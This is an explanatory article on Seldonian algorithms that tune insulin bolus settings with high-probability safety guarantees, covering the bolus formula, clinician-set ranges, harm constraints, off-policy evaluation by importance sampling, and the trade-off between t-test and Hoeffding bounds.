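# High-probability safety guarantees for learned insulin dosing

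## What does an automated insulin system decide, and what can go wrong?

Automated insulin delivery (AID), also called closed loop or an artificial pancreas, is a diabetes treatment in which software adjusts a person's insulin based on readings from a glucose sensor. It matters most in type 1 diabetes, an autoimmune disease that damages the insulin-producing beta cells of the pancreas. The 2026 review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* gives an estimate of 9.5 million cases worldwide in 2025, up 13% since 2021.

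The hormone insulin lets glucose pass from the blood into the cells. When the body makes too little, glucose builds up in the blood, and the person has to take synthetic insulin for life. Too much synthetic insulin can push glucose so low that the person loses consciousness or dies. Doctors set each patient's doses by hand, largely from experience. Machine learning could tune the doses from the patient's own records, but a bad change would be repeated at every meal until somebody caught it. Seldonian algorithms, a family of learning methods, address that danger by changing the dosing only when past data show, with a chosen confidence, that harm will not increase.

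### The sensor, the pump and the algorithm

A continuous glucose monitor has a small sensor under the skin that measures glucose in the fluid between the cells and reports a value every few minutes. A pump delivers rapid-acting insulin into the tissue under the skin. The control algorithm uses the readings to compute how much insulin the pump should give. Some of that insulin is basal, the continuous background supply that holds glucose steady between meals. The rest comes as boluses, larger doses that cover a meal or lower high glucose.

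Systems differ in how much of this they automate. In November 2012 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a range of designs. A threshold-suspend system only reduces or stops insulin when glucose reaches or approaches a low limit. A control-to-range system also acts at an upper limit and leaves the insulin alone between the two. A control-to-target system is a fully closed loop that steers towards one glucose value around the clock, and the user only calibrates the sensor. In a hybrid system, the algorithm handles the background insulin, and in advanced versions some corrections too, while the user announces each meal and takes a bolus for it. Most current systems are still hybrid, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

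### The bolus formula

So somebody, or something, has to work out the dose for a meal. The usual bolus calculator does it with one line of arithmetic, here in the form that the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial on safe learning for diabetes treatment, uses:

dose = carbohydrate / CR + (glucose − target) / CF

The carbohydrate ratio (CR) is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor (CF) is the fall in glucose, in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), that one unit should produce. The dose formula divides by both, so a smaller CR or CF means a larger dose. When glucose is below target, the correction term is negative and reduces the meal dose.

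Suppose a person with a glucose of 180 mg/dL and a target of 108 is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. With a CR of 10 and a CF of 12.5, the dose is 6 units for the meal plus 5.76 for the correction, about 11.8 in total. Lowering the CR to 8.5 and the CF to 10 raises these to 7.06 and 7.2 units, about 14.3 in total. The changes look modest, but they increase the dose by 21%. If the original values were exactly right for this person, the extra 2.5 units would carry glucose about 31 mg/dL below the target, to roughly 77. That is still above the usual threshold for a low, but close enough that a miscounted meal or a walk after dinner could cause one.

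Someone with a CF of 12.5 needs a lot of insulin. One rule of thumb sets CF at 1,700 divided by the total daily dose, which would put this person at 136 units a day. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) applies the same rule to its simulated patients. The adults among them average about 43 units a day, which gives a CF of roughly 40. For such a person, 2.5 surplus units would lower blood glucose by about 100 mg/dL.

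Clinicians set CR and CF empirically, using the patient's history and habits and their own experience. The values vary widely between people. Among the simulated adults of Dalla Man and colleagues, CR ranges from 7.2 to 29.5 grams per unit, so the meal part of the dose for 60 g of carbohydrate is about 8 units for one adult and 2 for another.

### Why glucose is hard to control

Injected insulin acts slowly. According to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, the rapid-acting kind starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. The sensor adds another lag because glucose in the tissue fluid trails glucose in the blood, and this lag matters most when glucose is changing fast, after a meal or during exercise. *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine* (Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou, 2016) put the delay at up to 30 minutes for sensing and up to 20 for absorption, and allowed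 for a total of almost an hour. An algorithm that responds to a meal only after the sensor reading rises therefore delivers insulin late, which largely explains why users still have to announce their meals.

No one can remove insulin from the body once the pump has delivered it. If the dose is too large, the pump can stop adding more and the person can eat sugar. Some designs can also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

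Insulin's slow action also makes doses overlap. Suppose the person in the example takes the 11.8 units and measures 220 mg/dL 90 minutes later. The formula alone now gives a dose of another 9 units, although much of the earlier dose has yet to act. Clinicians call this stacking. Practical calculators guard against it by subtracting an estimate of the insulin still active in the body, known as insulin on board, but the estimate assumes a speed of absorption and can be wrong.

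Meanwhile, the right dose keeps changing. People misjudge how much carbohydrate they eat, and fat and protein can delay the rise in glucose and prolong it for hours. Insulin sensitivity, the strength of the body's response to a given dose, varies with exercise, illness, stress and the time of day. A CR that works at breakfast may produce too large a dose at dinner.

### Lows and highs

Diabetes specialists have agreed to classify glucose below 70 mg/dL as hypoglycemia, below 54 as clinically serious hypoglycemia, and above 180 as high. The share of time a person spends between 70 and 180 is called time in range, and it is the standard summary of how well a treatment controls glucose.

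Low glucose causes harm immediately. It begins with palpitations, sweating and hunger and can progress to confusion, coma and death. High glucose does most of its damage over years, to the eyes, kidneys, nerves and blood vessels, and one afternoon at 220 mg/dL adds very little. But a person who gets almost no insulin for some hours, for instance because of a blocked pump tube, can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which the body burns fat for fuel and the blood turns acidic. A safety rule that counts only low glucose would miss ketoacidosis, which the FDA guidance lists with severe hypoglycemia among the events that a trial should report.

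Anyone who wants software to tune insulin has to turn this imbalance into numbers. Daskalaki and colleagues weight lows ten times as heavily as highs. In the Seldonian Toolkit tutorial, the penalty grows with the square of the distance above the 108 mg/dL target and with the fifth power of the distance below it. (The exponent is in the tutorial's code but missing from the printed equation.) Under this formula, a reading of 70 gets about the same penalty as one of 194, and a reading of 54 gets the same penalty as one of 315. Both schemes are judgments about how much worse a low is than a high, and a different judgment would lead the same software to different doses.

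### What a machine can learn

Much of the research on learned dosing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by acting and learning from the results. At each step the program receives a description of the situation, called the state, picks an action, and gets a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. In the Seldonian Toolkit tutorial, one round is one day of treatment. The action is a choice of CR and CF in the morning, glucose is read every three minutes, and the reward is the average penalty over the day's 480 readings. Reinforcement learning suits insulin dosing in one respect, because each dose affects the glucose level that later doses act on. But it traditionally learns by trial and error, which here means giving a person wrong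 doses along the way.

The most modest use of learning keeps the bolus formula and tunes the numbers in it. Daskalaki and colleagues do this for the basal rate and the carbohydrate ratio. At the end of each day, their program summarizes the glucose record in two numbers, one for the time above 180 and one for the time below 70, and converts them into a percentage change in each setting for the next day. That change gives equal weight to the learned rule and a fixed, cautious rule that never proposes more than 10%. The program also adds a little random noise to explore new settings, and reduces the noise as the highs and lows shrink. On simulated patients, with errors in the meal estimates and insulin sensitivity that varied over the day, the method kept glucose in the normal range 93.02% of the time and below it 0.27% of the time. These averages are very good, but the method doesn't quantify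 the chance that the next day's change will make things worse for a particular patient.

A program can also learn the whole dosing policy instead of using the formula. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the next dose from recent readings, past doses and meals. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* takes this approach with simulated patients. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from January 2026, combines deep reinforcement learning with a conventional controller. The network can learn patterns that two settings cannot express, such as a different response to the same reading in the middle of the night. It can also produce doses that no formula would, and a doctor cannot check its weights because they have no medical meaning.

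Learning can also be limited to forecasting glucose, with a conventional controller using the forecast to choose the dose. The oldest standard controller, PID (proportional–integral–derivative), reacts to how far glucose is from target, how much error has built up and how fast glucose is changing, without making a forecast. Model predictive control (MPC) runs a mathematical model of the patient forward in time and chooses the insulin that keeps predicted glucose closest to target. A learned forecast can replace that model. The dosing logic stays familiar, but as Al-Dhaleai and colleagues point out, MPC gets worse when the model does not fit the patient, and a forecast that is too high leads to too much insulin. Training on old records can also bias the forecast. If a patient always corrected high readings with insulin, the records show those readings coming down, and a program trained on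 glucose alone may predict the same fall even when no insulin is given.

CR and CF appeal to clinicians because they are two numbers in familiar units, and clinicians can set limits on them. A doctor who would never let a patient's CR go below 8 can make that a limit in the software. In the Seldonian Toolkit tutorial, a physician proposes a range for each setting, and the algorithm searches only within that range.

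### Simulated patients

Nearly all of this research starts on a computer, and most of it uses the UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator or its descendants. Built by teams at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, the simulator is a set of equations that track glucose and insulin through the body. Food passes through the stomach and gut into the blood, the liver releases glucose, the tissues use it, and insulin enters the blood from under the skin. Each virtual patient is one set of values for the equations' parameters, and the 2008 version came with 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The simulator also models the pump and the glucose sensor, including the sensor's errors. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of glucose monitoring and control, reports that a day of treatment takes under two seconds to simulate.

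The FDA accepted the simulator on January 18, 2008, as a substitute for animal trials, according to slides by one of its developers, Cobelli (2022). By that April the Virginia team had approval for a trial in people based on simulation alone. The acceptance covers only preclinical testing, the stage before a device is first tested in people, and only certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms. Dalla Man and colleagues add that the agency had accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor for single meals only. The virtual patients in both versions had the same insulin sensitivity all day, so simulating several meals would not be realistic. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the model to a full day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*. The agency still wants clinical studies for a device on its way to market, according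 to FDA's *Clinical Studies and the Development of the Artificial Pancreas*.

Researchers outside the two universities mostly use the simulator in one of two other forms. T1DMS is the commercial version, which Epsilon sells under license from the University of Virginia. It runs inside the engineering software MATLAB and, according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*, comes with 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children by default. The other is simglucose, a free Python approximation of the 2008 version, also with 30 patients. Machine-learning researchers tend to prefer simglucose because, according to *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, the commercial version confines an algorithm to a block inside MATLAB's simulation tool.

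The FDA accepted the original UVA/Padova simulator, not simglucose, but papers that use simglucose often mention the approval. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* does so and also claims "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability". The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial, which also uses simglucose, calls the program an imperfect approximation and warns that its results may not be precisely realistic.

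## What exactly does a high-probability safety guarantee promise?

With a Seldonian algorithm, the doctor sets the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm will make a harmful change, and the algorithm's designer must keep the probability within that limit. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) proposed the framework and used insulin dosing as one of its two main applications. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Science* as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019).

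The name honors Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who reasons about the future in probabilities. Asimov's robots, in contrast, obey laws that forbid them to let a human come to harm. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, a press release about the *Science* paper, Thomas explains that such laws demand certainty and leave the robots "paralyzed with indecision". Insulin software that had to be certain of never making things worse would likewise be unable to change anything, because it learns from a few months of one person's records, and those months may have been unusual.

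### The optimization problem

An ordinary learning algorithm searches for the policy θ with the highest score f(θ), which it can only estimate from data. A designer can subtract a penalty for harm from the score, but even a huge penalty gives no protection if a short data record happens to contain no episodes of low blood sugar.

Thomas and colleagues write down a problem for the designer instead, and what the designer has to choose is an algorithm:

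maximize f(a) over all algorithms a in A, subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is all the data the algorithm receives, for instance 90 days of one patient's glucose readings, meals and settings. The algorithm a turns data into a policy, and a(D) is the policy it returns from D. A is the set of algorithms the designer will consider. The objective f(a) scores how well an algorithm does its main job. For insulin, this is the expected reward of the policy it returns, with penalties for both high and low glucose. The function g measures the harm a policy does, and any value above zero is unacceptable. The failure probability δ is the maximum allowed probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy, for example 0.05.

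The designer has to make the inequality hold without knowing which harm a future user will want to avoid. The user picks g from a class the designer has prepared, and also picks δ, without needing to know which settings are dangerous. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website on the framework, describes a medical researcher who looks through past glucose traces and marks the ones that dip too low. The algorithm then has to work out which settings would cause more of this harm.

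If no proposed policy passes the safety test, the algorithm returns No Solution Found and the patient keeps the current policy. This counts as satisfying the constraint, so g(No Solution Found) is at most zero. (The preprint prints this inequality the wrong way round, and the *Science* version corrects it.) An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would therefore be Seldonian, even though it would never improve a patient's dosing. The objective f favors more useful algorithms, but finding the best one is generally intractable, and an algorithm only has to satisfy the constraint to be called Seldonian.

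The insulin algorithm's guarantee is approximate because it assumes that certain averages follow a normal distribution, so the true failure rate could be somewhat above 5%. Algorithms whose guarantees rest on such approximations are called quasi-Seldonian. In *Science*, Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state these assumptions openly. They also warn against calling an algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it is only for data that fit the assumption, when real data fit it only roughly.

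### Where the probability comes from

For a given patient, a policy either increases expected harm or it doesn't, and this isn't random even if nobody knows which is true. Under this framework, it therefore makes no sense to say that a CR of 9 has a 95% chance of being safe for someone.

The randomness is in the data. If the same patient could live through the same three months many times, with different meals, sensor errors and days of poor absorption, each run would produce a different record D, and the algorithm might return a different policy for each. If δ is 0.05, at most about 5 of every 100 records would lead the algorithm to return a policy that breaks the safety constraint. Thomas and colleagues call this a common point of confusion, understandably, since a real patient has only one record.

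When the algorithm does change the pump's settings, the chance that the new policy is worse than the old one can be much higher than 5%. Suppose the algorithm returns No Solution Found for 90 of the 100 records and changes the settings for the other 10. Five of those 10 changes could be harmful and the guarantee would still hold, because the 5% is a share of all 100 records, including the 90 that led to no change.

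The guarantee also does not limit how bad a failure can be. A policy that slightly raises the expected harm and one that doubles it both have g above zero, so each counts as one failure. Only the clinician-set range limits how far a failed update can go.

The Seldonian constraint applies to the policy the algorithm returns after searching and comparing candidates. This avoids a problem with the simpler rule of accepting any policy that looks safe on the data with 95% confidence. Thomas and colleagues rejected that rule because its errors add up across candidates. Their insulin experiment had 27 candidate policies. If each harmful one has a 5% chance of looking safe, the upper bound on the chance that at least one does is 27 × 0.05 = 1.35, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. An algorithm that then picks the most promising of the policies that look safe may well pick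 a harmful one.

### The clinician's range and the safety constraint

The clinician-set range restricts A, the set of allowed algorithms. Thomas and colleagues imagined a diabetologist who permits a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15, and they included only algorithms in A that never return values outside those limits. Checking this takes no statistics, because the software just compares two numbers with their limits, and the result doesn't depend on the patient's record.

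In the earlier example, a person is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate with glucose 72 mg/dL above target. Within this range, the bolus formula gives between about 10.3 and 14.3 units. The range doesn't cap the dose, though. If the person enters 120 g by mistake, the formula adds 5.5 to 7.1 units, and catching the mistake requires a separate check on each dose.

The safety constraint limits what happens to the patient's glucose, and it holds only with high probability. A doctor could make the constraint unnecessary by choosing a range that contained only safe settings, but would have to know which settings those are. Thomas and colleagues ran 44,000 simulated days, or about 120 years of treatment, to map how a single simulated adult responds to different settings. No doctor has such a map of a real patient. The range in their experiment included bad settings, since a CR near 8.5 gave this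 adult frequent lows.

The algorithm's output is also a range. Each day the system draws a CR and a CF at random from the clinician's range, with every value equally likely. After enough days, the algorithm may propose a smaller range to draw from. The 27 candidate ranges in the experiment were smaller rectangles, each with a quarter of the original area. A CR from 9.75 to 11 combined with a CF from 12.5 to 15 would be about that size.

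Settings are drawn at random because an algorithm can't learn from settings that nobody tries. Bastani (2014), an earlier insulin study whose setup the preprint adapts, added random noise to the insulin dose itself, which makes it hard to foresee what the system will recommend. A range is much easier to judge. The doctor can see at a glance from the two intervals that the proposal moves towards smaller meal doses, and knows that every value in it lies within limits the doctor has already approved.

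The safety constraint applies to the average over the whole proposed range. A range can therefore pass even though one corner of it, which the system will use on some mornings, produces more lows than the old policy did.

### What the insulin constraint measures

For insulin, the safety constraint is that the expected low-glucose penalty must be no greater than under the initial policy. If L(θ) is the expected penalty under policy θ, and θ₀ is the initial policy, then

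g(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ₀)

and g is above zero exactly when the new policy is worse. The preprint computes the penalty for each reading G, in millimoles per liter (mmol/L, the other common unit for glucose), as

penalty = (6 − G)² / 5 if G is below 6, and 0 otherwise

UMass Amherst quotes Thomas as saying that a user can tell the machine not to make changes that "would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia". This formula instead penalizes any reading below 6 mmol/L (108 mg/dL), although hypoglycemia starts at 70 mg/dL, and the penalty grows as the reading falls. A healthy reading of 100 mg/dL gets a penalty of 0.04, a reading of 70 gets 0.89 and a reading of 54 gets 1.80. In *Science*, Thomas and colleagues mostly refer to the prevalence of "low blood sugar", with especially large penalties for hypoglycemia, which is a more accurate description.

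The difference matters because small penalties add up. Suppose a new policy raises a patient's glucose from 90 mg/dL to 110 for four hours a day. Neither level is a problem, but the change removes enough penalty to offset 23 minutes a day at 50 mg/dL, which is clinically serious. The policy would satisfy the constraint while giving the patient a new daily episode of hypoglycemia. The constraint allows this extreme case, although a policy that raises glucose for four hours will usually reduce the lows too.

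Averaging over time has a similar effect. Half an hour a day at 65 mg/dL for 30 days produces the same total penalty as a single night with six hours at 40 and no other lows that month, although the daily lows are a nuisance and the long one could put someone in a coma. If the old policy caused the daily lows and the new one would cause one such night a month, g would be about zero. Squaring makes deep lows count for more, but not by enough to reflect the difference in danger. A steeper penalty, such as the fifth power in the Seldonian Toolkit tutorial, would give deep lows more weight, and a user is free to choose one.

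The constraint is also relative, so a dangerous initial policy allows dangerous updates. If the initial settings give someone a serious low every week, an updated policy that does the same satisfies the constraint. In this experiment, the initial policy draws settings at random from the clinician's whole range, which includes the CR values near 8.5 that cause frequent lows. L(θ₀) therefore averages over good and bad settings. If the clinician extends the range towards larger doses, the baseline penalty rises, and so does the amount of low glucose that an update may cause.

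This constraint does not limit high glucose. High glucose lowers the score f, so the algorithm favors policies that avoid it, but there is no guarantee. A policy that gives too little insulin would easily satisfy the constraint. A user can add a second constraint, and Thomas and colleagues mention one on the average time with high glucose. Each constraint then has its own δ. If both are 0.05, the chance that at least one constraint fails can be as high as 10%, unless the user merges them into a single g that is above zero whenever either limit is broken. The framework does not address harmful behavior that the user never considered, as Thomas and colleagues state at the outset.

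### Capping the share of harmful days

For a user who cares about events, the simplest option is to label each past day as harmful or not and require that harmful days become no more likely than they were. The preprint also allows this, and UMass Amherst's website uses it, with labels marking glucose traces that fall below the threshold for hypoglycemia. The phrase "frequency of hypoglycemia" is roughly right here, though strictly it means the frequency of days with at least one low, since a day with three lows counts once.

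In a footnote, Thomas and colleagues give a variant that drops the comparison with the old policy and sets an absolute limit, β. Score a harmful day as 0 and any other day as 1. If p is the probability of a harmful day under a policy, the expected score is 1 − p. Now define

g(θ) = 1 − β − (1 − p) = p − β

and the constraint g(θ) ≤ 0 holds exactly when p is at most β.

The formula now involves two small probabilities that are easy to mix up. Suppose a doctor calls a day harmful if any reading falls below 54 mg/dL, and sets β to 0.02 and δ to 0.05. β limits how often harmful days occur, so a policy that meets the limit can still give the patient one harmful day in 50, or about seven a year. δ is the chance that the algorithm, because of an unlucky record, returns a policy with more harmful days than that. Reducing δ to 0.001 would make such mistakes much rarer, but the patient could still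 have seven harmful days a year under a policy that passed correctly. Reducing β to 0.002 would lower the limit to less than one harmful day a year and leave the chance of a mistake at 5%.

Thomas and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure. A neural network classifies tumors, and the user wants it to miss a malignant one at most 0.1% of the time. The 0.1% applies to the network, while δ applies to the training process that produced it.

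Chance-constrained programming, an older branch of mathematics, has dealt with limits like β since the 1950s. It usually assumes that the user knows the probability distribution of future conditions, which for insulin would mean knowing how likely every combination of meals, exercise and absorption is for this patient. The user could then calculate p directly and would not need δ. A Seldonian algorithm has only the patient's record, and δ allows for the risk that the record is misleading.

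Replacing the relative constraint with a cap keeps a bad starting policy from loosening the safety requirement, but it can also block improvements. Suppose 10% of days are harmful under the current settings, the cap β is 0.02, and the best available policy would lower the rate to 4%. That policy exceeds the cap, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found and the patient stays at 10%, even though the guarantee still holds. The relative constraint would have allowed the improvement. Counting harmful days also ignores severity, so a brief dip to 53 mg/dL counts as much as a night at 40.

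None of these constraints is right for every patient. For someone whose settings are already reasonable, a relative limit on days below 54 mg/dL looks easier to defend than the preprint's averaged penalty, because a doctor can explain it in one sentence. But the limit uses less of the information in each day's readings, and serious lows may be rare, so it could take longer to test.

### Many patients and many updates

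The guarantee covers one run of the algorithm on one patient's data, but a manufacturer would want to run it for many patients, and repeatedly for each one.

Suppose 10,000 people each get one update with δ = 0.05. The guarantee allows up to 500 of them, on average, to receive settings that are worse than their old ones, as measured by the chosen g. The real number may be far lower, and some of those people would be only slightly worse off. But nobody could identify them without watching their glucose after the update, because their new settings passed the same test as everyone else's. One patient might reasonably accept a 5% risk in return for a probable improvement, but a company or regulator considering 500 people might not. Lowering that limit to five people would require δ = 0.0005, and a stricter test needs more data.

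Repeated updates are a harder problem. Thomas and colleagues state the framework for a single batch of data, so for a series of updates one has to do the arithmetic separately. The chance that at least one update fails is never greater than the sum of the individual chances. With 20 updates at 0.05 each, the sum is 1, and the guarantee for the series as a whole is empty. If the failures are independent and each happens at the full 5% rate, the chance of at least one is

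1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. How soon a patient gets there depends on the schedule. Diabetologists usually adjust CR and CF every three to six months, according to the preprint, and at that pace 20 updates take five to ten years. A program that changes the settings every day, as the one by Daskalaki and colleagues does, would need less than three weeks.

The remedy is to choose a total failure probability and divide it among the updates. For a total of 5% over 20 updates, each gets δ = 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This works even if the failures are related, because the sum bound doesn't require independence. Thomas and colleagues do the same within a single update, splitting δ among the candidate policies.

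Equal shares require knowing the number of updates in advance, and a person may use a pump for decades. One alternative is to give update number k a share of

δₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1))

The first update gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the twentieth about 0.00012. The shares never add up to more than 0.05, however many updates follow. But each update has to pass a stricter test than the last, so the system becomes less likely to change as the patient gets older. A doctor could instead set a yearly limit on the risk, such as 0.05 split over four quarterly updates at 0.0125 each. This keeps the system able to adapt, but the total risk keeps growing over the patient's lifetime.

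Any such budget has to count every attempt, including those that end in No Solution Found. If software repeats the test every night until something passes, each night adds another chance that a lucky record will let an unsafe policy through. The choice of baseline also matters. If each update only has to be no worse than the one before, then once an unsafe update passes, later updates can pass by matching a policy that already causes too many lows. Comparing every proposal with the doctor's original settings prevents this, provided those settings still suit the patient years later.

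## How can new dosing settings be tested on data from the old ones?

A doctor could find out whether a new range of settings causes fewer lows by prescribing it for three months, but the patient would bear the risk that it causes more. Off-policy evaluation avoids that risk by using data gathered under one policy to estimate how another would perform. It only works if the new settings were sometimes used under the old policy. In the preprint by Thomas and colleagues, random daily draws ensure this.

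### Algorithm 12 step by step

The preprint gives pseudocode for the procedure as Algorithm 12. The doctor's range, the measure of harm, δ and the list of candidate ranges must all be set before any data are collected.

At the end of each day, the software stores the CR and CF it drew that morning, along with the overall score and the low-glucose penalty, both computed from the glucose record.

After some months the algorithm processes the stored days. It begins with the old policy and computes a lower bound on its expected low-glucose penalty, which is the average over all days minus a margin for chance. Then it takes each candidate range in turn, reweights the days to represent life under that candidate, averages their penalties, and adds a margin to get an upper bound. A candidate survives only if its upper bound is no higher than the old policy's lower bound. (The preprint works with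 rewards, which are penalties with a minus sign, so there the two bounds swap roles.)

If no candidate survives, the algorithm returns No Solution Found. Otherwise it returns the survivor with the best estimated score. That estimate tends to be too high, because choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favors those with upward errors. This doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, since the bounds on harm cover all the candidates at once.

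However, the pseudocode never compares the winning range's score with the old policy's. If the only remaining range gave too little insulin and left the patient's glucose high all day, the algorithm would still return it unless the user had made the overall score a second safety constraint.

### Reweighting the record

Suppose the old policy used a CR of 9 on half the days and 11 on the other half, with average penalties of 0.5 and 0.1. A new policy would use 9 on a fifth of the days and 11 on the rest. Compared with the new policy, the record has too many days with a CR of 9, so each gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and too few with a CR of 11, so each of those gets 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The weighted average penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.1 = 0.18, which is the average the new policy would produce.

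Statisticians call this importance sampling. Write x for a pair of settings, y(x) for the expected penalty on a day with those settings, and old(x) and new(x) for the probabilities with which the two policies choose them. Then

expected penalty under the new policy = Σ new(x) y(x) = Σ old(x) × [new(x) / old(x)] × y(x)

The right-hand side is an average over days under the old policy, with each day's penalty multiplied by the weight new(x) / old(x). The software can estimate this average from the record because it has both probabilities and the recorded penalties. For settings that vary continuously, the sums become integrals and the probabilities become densities.

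Suppose a candidate range covers a quarter of the doctor's range, and both policies draw every value in their range equally often. The new policy is four times as likely as the old one to pick a setting inside the candidate range and never picks one outside. Each day inside therefore gets a weight of 4, and the rest get 0. If 45 of 180 days fall inside, the weights add up to 180, so the estimate is an ordinary average of those 45 days.

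But the draws are random, and 54 days could fall inside instead. The weights would then add up to 216, while the formula would still divide by 180. Even if all 54 days had a penalty of exactly 0.25, the estimate would be 0.30. The error comes from how many mornings the software happened to draw a setting from that part of the range, not from the patient's glucose.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, remove this error. (A policy's support is the set of settings it can choose.) Let c be the probability that the old policy draws a setting inside the candidate range, and k the number of days on which it did. Their estimate is

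(c / k) × the sum of weight × penalty over those k days

With c = 1/4 and a weight of 4, the two cancel, leaving the plain average of the days inside the range. Thomas and Brunskill prove that ordinary importance sampling uses the same formula but replaces c with the observed share of days inside, so the ordinary method estimates from data a probability that the software already knows. The new estimate is unbiased as long as at least one day falls inside.

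Both methods were tested on 30-day records from a simulated adult, adult#003, and the test was repeated 2,433 times. As the candidate ranges narrowed, the variance of the ordinary estimate approached 0.06, a standard deviation of about 0.24. The best and worst settings in the doctor's range differed in expected score by only about 0.06, so a typical error was four times the difference the method was supposed to detect. The unequal-support version did much better on narrow ranges, which were also the best treatments in this experiment.

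### A case with 180 days and 27 candidates

Take the preprint's 27 quarter-size candidates and its δ of 0.05, with a record of 180 days, roughly six months. The algorithm needs 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the old policy, and gives each a failure probability of 0.05 / 28, or about 0.0018. The chance that any of the 28 is wrong is then at most 0.05. (One sentence of the preprint divides by the number of candidates only, but its pseudocode divides by that number plus one.)

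To set the margins, the algorithm uses Student's t-test, which computes

margin = t × s / √n

where n is the number of days, s is the standard deviation of the daily penalties, and t is a multiplier that grows as the failure probability shrinks. For the old policy, with 180 days, t is about 2.95 and the margin is 0.22 s. For a candidate with 45 days, t is about 3.08 and the margin is 0.46 s. If the spread is the same in both groups, the candidate's average penalty has to be lower than the old policy's by 0.68 s. (This and the other figures for the 180-day case are calculations from the formulas, not results from the preprint.)

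The required improvement is large. If the old policy's daily penalty averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20, a candidate would need an average of 0.164 or less to pass, a reduction of 45%. A candidate that looked 30% better on its 45 days would fail, and if no other candidate passed, the patient would keep the old settings.

Testing many candidates accounts for part of this strictness. The required improvement would be 0.45 s with a single candidate and 0.93 s with 1,000, assuming each still had 45 days of data. It grows slowly because the tails of the t distribution fall off quickly, so a slightly larger margin makes an error many times rarer.

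The algorithm also loses some statistical power by bounding each policy separately. It guards against the old policy looking worse than it is and the candidate looking better than it is, both at once, even though the candidate's 45 days are among the old policy's 180. A single test could instead compare the 45 days inside the candidate range with the 135 outside it, since the old policy is a mixture of the two in known proportions. With 27 such tests, the required improvement would be about 0.38 s. Thomas and colleagues offer Algorithm 12 as an example of what their framework allows and say it is probably not optimal.

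### Student's t-test and Hoeffding's inequality

The t-test is exact only if the averages follow a normal distribution, which is why Algorithm 12 is only quasi-Seldonian. Averages of many independent days tend towards a normal distribution, but daily penalties for low glucose are skewed, with many days near zero and a few very bad ones, so 45 days may be too few for the average to be close to normal.

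Hoeffding's inequality makes no such assumption. If the daily penalties are independent and always lie between a and b, then the margin

(b − a) × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

gives a bound that fails with probability at most δ, whatever the shape of the distribution. The formula ignores how much the data actually vary, and allows for the worst case that fits between a and b.

For 45 days and a failure probability of 0.05 / 28, this margin is 27% of the distance from a to b. In the preprint's units, a reading of 36 mg/dL has a penalty of 3.2. If glucose never goes lower than that, a day's average penalty lies between 0 and 3.2, and the candidate's margin is 0.85. The old policy's margin adds another 0.42. In the example above, the old policy's average penalty was 0.30, so even a candidate that eliminated all low readings could not pass. That candidate would need about nine years of data, and the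 one that just passes the t-test after six months would need 43 years.

Thomas and colleagues saw a gap of similar size in an artificial task that involved predicting job applicants' aptitude without favoring one group. Their strictly Seldonian algorithm needed around 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time, and their quasi-Seldonian one needed about 1,500. *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (2024) reports a simulated comparison, unrelated to diabetes, in which the t-test also gave the tightest bounds and had an error rate around the permitted δ. Hoeffding's bounds were too loose to fit on the plot when the old policy nearly always chose the same action.

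*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes normality as "a false but reasonable assumption", which seems fair for penalties that vary moderately from day to day. Another approximate method, the bootstrap, measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that it cuts the data requirement by a factor of ten compared with exact bounds. The choice between approximate and exact bounds is still open in newer Seldonian work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies Seldonian constraints to language models, uses the t-test and gives Hoeffding's inequality as the alternative for bounded data.

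The assumption is much less reasonable for rare events. Suppose the user counts harmful days instead of averaging penalties. Nine of the 180 days were harmful, but none of those were among a candidate's 45. Because the candidate's days are all alike, the t-test computes a spread of zero, adds no margin, and passes the candidate. But a range that causes a harmful day slightly more often than one day in 20, and so is worse than the old policy appears to be, has nearly a 10% chance of producing 45 days without harm and passing, when the test was supposed to limit that chance to 0.18%.

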